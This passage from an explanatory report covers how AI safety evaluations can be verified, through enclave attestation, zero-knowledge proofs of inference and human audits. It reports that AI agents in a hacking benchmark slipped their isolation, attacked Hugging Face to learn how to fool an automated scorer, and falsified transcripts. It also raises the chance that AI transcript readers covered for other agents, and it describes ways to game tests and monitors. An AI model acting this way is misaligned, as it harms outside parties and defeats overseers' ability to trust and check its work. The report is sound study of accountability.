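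## Can proofs of computation show that a test was run, and run well?

Checking the signature on the entry of 3 March involves neither the model nor the tasks, but two technologies can produce evidence that is tied to both. Protected hardware can run the test and sign a record of which program, model and data produced the score. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model gave particular answers, without revealing the model's weights. Either one would make it very hard for a developer whose model solved 44 tasks to produce valid evidence that it solved only 24.

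### Two meanings of "attestation"

Engineers call the hardware's signed record an attestation. It contains hashes of the software that the machine loaded, and a chip signs them with a key that the machine's operator can't extract. In auditing and compliance, an attestation is a signed statement by a person or organisation that something meets a requirement. An executive could make this kind of attestation by signing the sentence "we tested this model as our safety framework requires", but it would prove no more than any other signed entry.

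In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) compares the two to an aircraft's logbook and flight recorder. The crew write the logbook, so readers depend on the crew's honesty. The manufacturer seals the flight recorder, and an independent investigator opens it. Sokolov counts the signed records an AI agent's software keeps of its own actions as logbooks, because "the witness is also the suspect". The invented developer's log is a logbook for the same reason.

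### A test inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory. It is designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software that the enclave loads. An outsider can compare those hashes with those of published software, and check the chip's signature on them with the hardware vendor's public key.

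Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests in enclaves. The invented developer and an auditor could use it like this:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs an attestation that covers the software and the public key, and both parties check it.
2. The developer uses the public key to encrypt the model's weights and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the test code and the 200 tasks. Neither party sees the other's material.
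3. The enclave runs the test code on the model and computes one overall result.
4. The chip signs an attestation that binds the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks. The enclave publishes it in a log.
5. After release, users send their questions to an enclave that loads the deployed model and shuts down if its hash doesn't match the tested one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the question, the model and the test result.

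This arrangement would catch the engineer who loaded the February checkpoint by mistake, because the released model would have a different hash. The developer would also find it much harder to run the test five times and report the best run. It never sees the auditor's tasks, so it can't try them elsewhere first, and the auditor knows how many times it has supplied them.

If a model is too large for the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues allow an extra first step, in which an enclave compresses the model and attests that the smaller version came from the larger one. The auditor can then test the smaller version while the developer deploys the full one. The attestation proves where the smaller model came from, but the two may behave differently, so the test results may not apply to the deployed model.

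### The price of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering news summaries, multiple-choice questions and toxic conversations. The enclaves had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so the model ran on ordinary processors, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each to save memory. Tokens, in the table below, are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

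| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, ordinary processor, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 |

The attested run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times in their summary, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave. Most of the extra cost therefore came from doing without a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, although it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine.

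Some newer GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, can work as part of an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected these to reduce the overhead to about five times, but didn't measure it. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on an H100 in its protected mode and reported an added delay of 0.44%. Both versions they compared ran inside the enclave, so the 0.44% is the delay from the record-keeping they added. Their experiment shows that a protected GPU can handle the work of an AI agent, but not how much delay the protection itself adds.

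### What the hardware leaves to trust

Anyone who relies on an attested run has to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on enclaves, including some that use malicious interrupts and tricks with memory addresses. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post from an IT firm, points out that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100 protects against. That exclusion matters a great deal if the machines are in the developer's own data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several vendors, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But a single broken enclave could then leak the weights or the secret tasks.

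Somebody also has to check that the software in the enclave does what it should. Sokolov's proposal shows how much depends on this. It would attach a hardware attestation to the entries in an AI agent's log. The software hashes the outcome of an action together with a fresh random value from the checker, and the chip signs the hash along with its measurements of the machine, one of which identifies the model. In a small trial, the check

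- accepted a genuine record;
- flagged a swapped model;
- rejected an old attestation presented as new;
- rejected a record whose outcome had changed.

Sokolov calls this a feasibility demonstration. It emulated the chip in software and used an arbitrary value in place of the model's hash. Even a real chip would not guarantee a true test score, because the chip signs whatever hash the software passes to it. If an employee typed "24 of 200" into the record after a run that ended at 44, the chip would bind the false number to a genuine machine with the genuine model. To rule this out, the measured software must include the program that runs and scores the test, and it must prevent anyone from entering a score by hand. Schnabl and colleagues' design meets the first condition, and a reviewer of the published software would have to confirm the second.

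In a system designed by Shiina and colleagues, data derived from a user's prompt may leave an enclave for the AI provider or a third party only after a log has recorded its exact contents, its recipient and a stated reason. The log runs in a second enclave, and users can verify that the records they read come from the same log that the first enclave writes to. They designed this to protect users' privacy, but a test environment could apply the same rule to scores. If the enclave released no result until the log had recorded it, the developer couldn't look at five scores and then decide which one to log.

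Shiina and colleagues still assume that the hardware vendors are trustworthy, that users or a trusted third party have reviewed the code, and that the provider doesn't hide information inside the messages it declares. The "stated reason" in the log must also be taken on trust, because it is only the provider's own account.

An enclave wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's accidental break-ins, either. Shiina and colleagues note that running software in an enclave does not by itself restrict the software's network connections. The attestation could have listed the right test software while the machine was connected to the internet.

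### A proof that needs no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware vendor. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each test question, it then computes a proof that the committed weights produce the reported answer. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof without learning anything about the weights from it.

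Such a check can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation. Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that $C = AB$, where each matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Recomputing $AB$ in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of $n$ numbers, $r$, and test whether

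$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes only $3n^2$. For $n = 5{,}120$, that is about 1,700 times fewer. If even one number in $C$ is wrong, the two sides will differ for almost every choice of $r$. With whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime of about two billion, a wrong $C$ passes at most about once in two billion tries. Proof systems for AI models extend this kind of random check to every step of the calculation, and use commitments so that the checker doesn't need to see the matrices.

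*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to evaluations. The developer proves that the model produced each answer in a test and publishes the proofs together, so readers can work out the score. If the developer wants to keep the answers private, it can add another proof that reveals only the score. Users of the released model can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the same weights that were tested. The developer doesn't have to prove every answer it gives users, because random challenges could catch it whenever it substituted another model.

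At the time, this was far too slow for any model that might be dangerous. South and colleagues needed a separate proof for every token, and each proof took 2,781 seconds for a language model with only 250,000 parameters.

### Proving a model of 400 billion parameters

By November 2026, proof systems could handle models more than a million times larger. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo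 de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove that many.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. If each of the invented developer's 200 tasks took 4,096 tokens, proving the whole test would cost $12.80 and take about five hours. With ten attempts per task, it would cost $128. Proofs would cost more for a leading model, or for tasks on which a model works for hours with tools, but price is no longer a serious objection to proving a short test.

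Other published speeds need more caution. *NanoZK* (2026) projects its GPU times for a model the size of GPT-2 from measurements on smaller parts, and labels them as projections. A startup called Attestable announced speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second in August, but noze found no public software that an outsider could use to reproduce them.

Solberg puts Sable's soundness error, roughly the chance that a false proof passes, at $2^{-103}$. A valid signature had a likelihood ratio of 1, but for the claim that these weights produce these answers, a valid proof has a ratio large enough in theory to settle that claim.

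In practice, possible flaws in the software limit how much a proof can show. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic won't promise that FlashProve's paper, its machine-checked proofs of security and its running code all describe the same system. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a cheating developer could get a false proof past the checking software. The likelihood ratio is then about 100, which would raise odds of 4:1 to 400:1, far more than a signature could.

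### Which model the proof describes

FlashProve and Sable both prove that an answer came from a converted model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary AI services use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding depends on details such as how the service groups its requests. Small rounding differences can change which token the model picks, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the converted model's first-choice tokens, and none matched at every position.

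If the developer tests the converted model but releases the ordinary one, its proof applies to a model that closely resembles the one people use. It could release the converted model instead, with some loss of quality. Solberg found that two converted models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and within 1.7 points on school mathematics. These averages suggest that conversion largely preserves general ability, but they could easily miss a change in rare harmful responses.

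*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove answers from ordinary services, including floating-point arithmetic and random choice of tokens. Song is an independent researcher, and the result is new. One version took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song says part of the argument that the method keeps the weights secret is still open.

Secrecy is a problem for Sable too, because it isn't a zero-knowledge system. Each proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, or audits by someone the developer would trust with them.

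The proofs also differ in how much of an answer they cover. FlashProve's main benchmark proved one token per request. An optional mode checks every token, but by a looser standard. Solberg adds that FlashProve accepts a reply that was cut short as a valid shorter reply. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer could stop the model just before the last step of a solution and still have a valid proof. Sable prevents this by also proving that the model stopped where its rules required.

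A developer could also lower a score by adding hidden instructions before the auditor's question that tell the model to fail. Solberg's checker therefore has to receive the complete input, including any such instructions, and it rejects a proof that covers a different input.

None of these proofs covers what happens outside the model. When a model writes a program to solve a task, the proof shows that the model wrote it, but the score depends on what the program does when it runs. South and colleagues considered proving what the program does too, and expected that to be much harder. For a test like Anthropic's, in which Claude attacked a simulated network, an auditor would need separate evidence of how the network was set up and how it responded.

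### One model, six scores

Attested runs and zero-knowledge proofs answer two questions that a signed claim leaves open, and fail on two others.

| | Did the model produce this result? | Is the tested model the deployed one? | Is the test sound? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed claim** | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| **Attested run** | Yes, if the hardware is secure and the software is correct | Yes, for answers with a matching attestation | Not shown | Not shown |
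| **Zero-knowledge proof** | Yes, for the model's own answers, if the checking software is correct | Yes, for answers proved against the same commitment | Not shown | Not shown |

The hash of the test code helps with the third question because it fixes the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, so an auditor who can read the code knows exactly what the developer ran. But South and colleagues write that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and the hash is just as valid when the tasks are broken or the elicitation is weak.

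Schnabl and colleagues' own results illustrate this. One of their benchmarks was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They report or cite six scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Conditions | Score |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, outside the enclave, eight processor cores | 48.6% |
| 4-bit weights, inside the enclave | 51.4% |
| 4-bit weights, outside the enclave, four processor cores | 52.6% |
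| 4-bit weights, inside the enclave, leaving out unreadable answers | 57.4% |
| 16-bit weights, on a GPU | 58.9% |
| Published score, with five worked examples in the prompt | 66.7% |

The differences among the first three scores are probably due to chance, since a score near 50% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four points. The other differences come from choices about how to run and score the test. In the enclave, some of the model's answers weren't in the required format, and ignoring them instead of counting them as wrong adds six points. Testing the model with 16-bit weights adds a little more, and including worked examples in the prompt adds almost eight points on top of that.

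If MMLU measured a dangerous capability instead of general knowledge, and extra safeguards were required at 55%, the developer could produce a flawless attestation of 51.4%, on the right model, with the right hash in a public log. Three of the other five scores would be above the threshold. The attestation would show how the developer got 51.4%, but not whether that is the right score to compare with the threshold. If people can use the released model at full precision and put worked examples in their prompts, 66.7% is the better guide to what it can do.

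Proving that the answers are genuine also wouldn't strengthen a weak inference from them. If the developer proved that all 520 responses in its red-team test were genuine, Kaur's likelihood ratio would still be 0.77, because that calculation already assumed that the developer reported the count honestly.

In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the tasks before the enclave starts, and the enclave runs whatever they agreed on.

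## What can human auditors establish that cryptography cannot?

Somebody has to judge whether those tasks were the right ones and whether a score of 24 means what the developer says it means. An auditor, a person or body outside the developer's chain of command, can do this by checking the developer's records against other evidence. Financial auditors break a set of accounts into separate claims and test each one differently, and the same approach works for the hypothetical entry of 3 March, "test run on 1 March; 24 of 200 solved (12%); below threshold".

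### Four claims in one entry

| Claim | What it means for this entry | Ways to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The event occurred | The developer ran the test on 1 March, on the model it later released | Look for traces outside the log; interview the people who ran it |
| Nothing is missing | No other run belongs in the log | Start from other records and look for matching entries |
| The figures are accurate | The model solved 24 of the 200 tasks | Read transcripts; rerun the test; watch a new run |
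| The description is fair | "Below threshold" gives readers the right idea | Examine the tasks; try harder elicitation; ask staff what they make of the score |

A real test leaves traces that nobody made for an auditor. For example, the developer's scheduling software records which machines were busy on 1 March, and an engineer may have messaged a colleague about a run that crashed. The auditor can check whether these traces agree with the entry, then interview the engineer who started the test and the colleague who checked the score. It helps to interview them separately and ask for details nobody would rehearse, such as which file they loaded or how long the run took. An honest engineer who looks up the file name might discover that the test used the February checkpoint.

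To find missing entries, the auditor starts with the machine records for 1 March, looks for each job in the log, and asks about any that isn't there. Interviews also help, because to hide runs B to E, everyone who knew about them would have to give the same false answer to "How many times did you run it?"

If an outside party holds a relevant record, such as a cloud company's invoice, the auditor should get it directly from that party, because a copy that comes through the developer is only as reliable as the developer.

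Reading transcripts is a good way to check the figures. Suppose the model really solved 44 tasks and a faulty scoring script marked 20 of its successes as failures. The auditor picks 20 of the 176 "failed" transcripts at random. The chance of picking none of the wrongly marked ones is

$$\frac{156}{176} \times \frac{155}{175} \times \cdots \times \frac{137}{157} \approx 0.08$$

An auditor who can recognise a success has about a 92% chance of finding the fault by reading 20 transcripts. Rare problems, such as Anthropic's six bad runs among 141,006, are much harder to find this way.

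The auditor can also rerun the test, but needs to know how much scores vary by chance. Suppose, as before, that the model always solves 20 of the tasks and solves each of another 40 on one attempt in ten. About 97% of reruns would then give a score between 21 and 28, so a rerun that gave 44 would mean that something had changed between the two tests. A rerun that gave 24 would be reassuring about the model and the settings. It would not show that the scoring script works, because a faulty script would produce the same wrong score again, and that is a reason to read some transcripts as well.

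An auditor who watches a new run can see which checkpoint the engineers load and can test the network connection. An attested run can replace part of this, since the hardware records which program and model produced the score. But a new run is weak evidence about what happened in an earlier one, and engineers will probably take more care when an auditor is present.

No single procedure can settle whether the description is fair. The auditor may need a specialist to say how many of the tasks are unsolvable, and should ask the staff why they allowed only one attempt per task. The result might be a longer description: the model solved 24 tasks on the first attempt and 46 within ten attempts, 50 tasks were unsolvable, and the developer chose to count only first attempts and made that choice before seeing any scores. Readers could still disagree about whether the model was "below threshold", but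 they would know which results and choices that label depends on.

### What the log contributes to an audit

A log gives the auditor a fixed record to test. Without one, the developer could revise its records during the audit. Suppose the auditor announces a visit for April, and the developer realises that the machine records will show five runs. The developer could change its entry to "lowest of five runs", which is true, and the auditor would never learn that the developer had told everyone else something different. If an outsider already holds a fingerprint covering the entry of 3 March, the developer has to explain the original wording.

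Before an auditor tells the developer which 20 transcripts are in the sample, the auditor should check that the log already contains a hash of the transcript file. If the developer then altered those transcripts, the file would no longer match the hash.

Auditors could also use a log for their own reports. Developers often review an auditor's report before publication and remove confidential material. An auditor could log a hash of the full report, with a random string added, before the developer sees it. A regulator who later obtained the full text could then confirm that it was the auditor's original and compare it with the published version.

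### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on that investigation, for which two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

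The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, how they worked together and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The team was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

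The team could not rerun anything with the main model, as an auditor would want to, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers had no access either. The team read transcripts and messages and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It also had a little outside confirmation from Hugging Face, which reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and this matched the transcripts.

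The team's hardest problem was the completeness of the data. On the first visit, in late July, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more when the team asked for a broader set. It also supplied the contents of the main message board, over 70,000 messages and files, but only late on the last day. The team wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions. It proposed a fuller set of data, and OpenAI replied that assembling one would take substantial extra time.

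On the second visit, the team measured what was missing from the transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. It estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity.

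OpenAI then invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI had selected them with a simple text search for agents that had used the board, similar to a search the team had proposed. The team now had about 1,300 transcripts and repeated its test with 100 new messages.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
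| Found the agent, or the agent behind an automated script, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found nothing | 1 |

If an auditor can't trace one message in a sample of 100, and the other 99 matches are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true share of untraceable messages is below about 4.7%. Many transcripts still lacked short stretches of activity, so the team estimated that it had covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

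If OpenAI had signed and logged the first 285 transcripts, every signature could have been valid even though about 70% of the activity was missing. The team discovered the gap by comparing the transcripts with a second record. That record also came from OpenAI, so the comparison could not rule out that OpenAI had removed the same events from both, though the team saw no sign of this.

The investigators' freedom to report gaps probably also helped them. OpenAI had agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. If OpenAI had not supplied more data, the investigators would have had to state in the published report that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity.

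The team also inferred the agents' motive from what the agents had written in their reasoning. It found that they could already produce the benchmark's answers and had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected many media accounts, which said that the agents had broken in to steal the answers.

The team also found that agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A log would have preserved those passages exactly as the agents left them, and they would have passed every check.

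### When AI reads the evidence

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only a million, or about 750,000 English words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading all of them would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The team had six days, so it used AI agents to do most of the reading.

Researchers call this kind of work log analysis, where a "log" is a step-by-step record of what an AI agent did. Kirgis and colleagues argued for it in 2026. Several of the problems described earlier support their argument, because scores alone could not have revealed them. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by examining how the model had solved its tasks, and Anthropic found its accidental break-ins by reviewing old transcripts.

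The AI readers were often unreliable. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it hard to follow. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

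The readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR could not rule out that its readers had lied to protect other agents, although the team noticed no specific case. METR concluded that it understood this incident less well than simpler ones that people could investigate by hand, but thought that an investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

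An auditor can measure how often an AI reader misses things by having a person reread some of the transcripts that the AI marked as clean. If a person checks 59 of them at random and finds no problems, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the clean-marked transcripts contain a problem, because

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.049$$

Spot checks only work if the person doing them can recognise a problem. The team found spot checks difficult because a single message or line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context. Using a model from a different developer to read the transcripts might reduce the risk that the model favours the agents it is checking, but that would not make the transcripts easier for people to understand.

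### The terms, and the objections to them

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. For example, the private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

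Critics objected that three people were too few for an incident this large, that the scope was too narrow, and that the team had relied on a model that took part in the attack. One said that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite anyone back. Another argued that the investigators should have pressed OpenAI to include earlier events, and withdrawn publicly if it refused.

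The investigators had anticipated some of this. They wrote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew they risked discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admitted these concerns had influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

The investigators say they edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. That seems a good reason to trust its measurements more than its tone, since the result of the tracing test would have been hard to soften without lying, while the emphasis would have been easy to soften.

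Outsiders learned things they could not have learned from OpenAI alone, though the critics are right that the scope left out some of the most important questions. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omitted the prompt it had given the agents. The outside team described the instructions in general terms. The instructions restricted the agents to one specified way of breaking into each target. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew an attack on Hugging Face was out of bounds.

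### Levels of assurance

An audit could be a three-week test of one model or years of unrestricted access to a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit of a frontier developer include a level of assurance, meaning how confident the auditor is in its conclusions. They stress that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
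|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; sabotaged monitoring |
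| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, the auditor would take the developer's word that run A was the only run. At level 2, the auditor would see samples of the testing logs and repeat some of the developer's tests, so it might well notice that somebody had picked the lowest of five scores. But a level 2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. If the developer had deleted every trace of runs B to E, the auditor would need the continuous access of level 3 or the hardware checks of level 4.

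Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought level 3 might become practical in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The Hugging Face investigation doesn't clearly match any one level, because it was far shorter than a typical level 1 audit but the team saw raw reasoning from over a thousand runs. It used $400,000 of computing in six days, which suggests that the cost estimates could be too low for audits that rely on AI to read transcripts.

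An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the most visible system while the greater risk lies in another. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a different model, a research system that OpenAI never meant to release. Even a perfect audit of GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed little about that system.

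If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Suppose the developer will not show the machine records for 1 March. The auditor should tell readers that the developer withheld the records that would have revealed any other runs, and that they should therefore trust the score of 24 less. It would not be enough to report that the auditor found no evidence of other runs.

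### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026, two leading developers had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer periods. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first agreement in September. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, leads the work. Its evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The deal isn't exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once.

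OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes their tasks.

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
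| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and whether OpenAI's systems can recognise it |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are good enough and, in 2027, how it uses the results to decide on a release |

Transluce's work in 2027 will come closest to testing the claim "below threshold", because Transluce will examine how the company gets from a result to a decision.

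ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors can access, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and discussions with the researchers responsible. But OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance on which models, periods and questions Apollo will study, and OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons.

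Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how hard it can be to publish what an auditor learns in an interview. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

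Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical developer tells an auditor, "We ran it five times." Under terms like Apollo's, the auditor couldn't publish this unless the developer confirmed it or the auditor found the five runs in the machine records. This protects the developer from gossip and misunderstandings, and still gives the auditor a valuable lead. But if the records no longer exist, the developer can keep the finding out of the report by declining to confirm it.

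The assessors may also hear less than they need to. In a story carried by WXPR, NPR reported that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. A critic quoted in the story said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an engineer complained to a colleague on Slack about a broken scoring script, an auditor under these terms might never find out. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

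An earlier pilot at OpenAI had stricter publication terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the company's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws they had found affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

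These arrangements are all voluntary. OpenAI says its agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading AI companies promised to accept outside assessment. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders see, study and publish. Illinois will require audits by law from 2028, but this requirement will be much less useful if developers can still choose friendly auditors and decide which records to show them.

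### Pay, skill and the wrong bank statements

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. According to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* in The Straits Times, Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has other business with Anthropic, including a joint business group the two companies announced in December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture's existing partnership appears to conflict with the condition on other business.

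An auditor can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, although critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It still needs the companies' permission to do much of its work. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR also reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, and Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

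Skilled auditors are also scarce. Checking the invented entry thoroughly would take someone who understands the dangerous subject, someone who can get the best performance out of a model, and someone who can trace jobs through the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for the parts it can't do itself. The profession has no agreed standards yet, but METR has started to publish guides for such work. One of them, listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers whether a developer's own agents could get away with serious harm.

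Even established auditors with professional standards can miss a large fraud. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, could not confirm that €1.9 billion supposedly in its bank accounts existed. EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for years. The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard claimed to hold there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Two Philippine banks that were supposed to hold the missing €1.9 billion said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents recording its deposits there were fake.

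Logging those screenshots would not have helped, because EY needed an answer from the bank itself. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know how many jobs the hypothetical developer ran on 1 March needs the cloud company's own records. If the developer used its own data centre, the auditor has to go there and examine the machines.

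## Does a permanent record make developers more honest, or outsiders too trusting?

Few people who rely on a developer's safety log will ever visit its data centre or interview its engineers. The log can still help them if the risk of exposure makes the developer write more accurate entries. But it harms them if they stop asking whether an entry is true once it has passed its checks.

The argument that a permanent record makes developers more honest starts from the accountability that Birkholz and colleagues describe in RFC 9943. A developer can't take back an entry it has signed and logged, so a false entry remains as evidence against the developer.

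A log also stops a developer from lying with hindsight. Without one, the developer can change its reported score from 24 to 14 in June if someone misuses the model in May, and leave it alone otherwise. The log forces it to choose a number in March, before it knows what will go wrong or which documents will leak, and its later entries have to agree with that number.

### When a false entry pays

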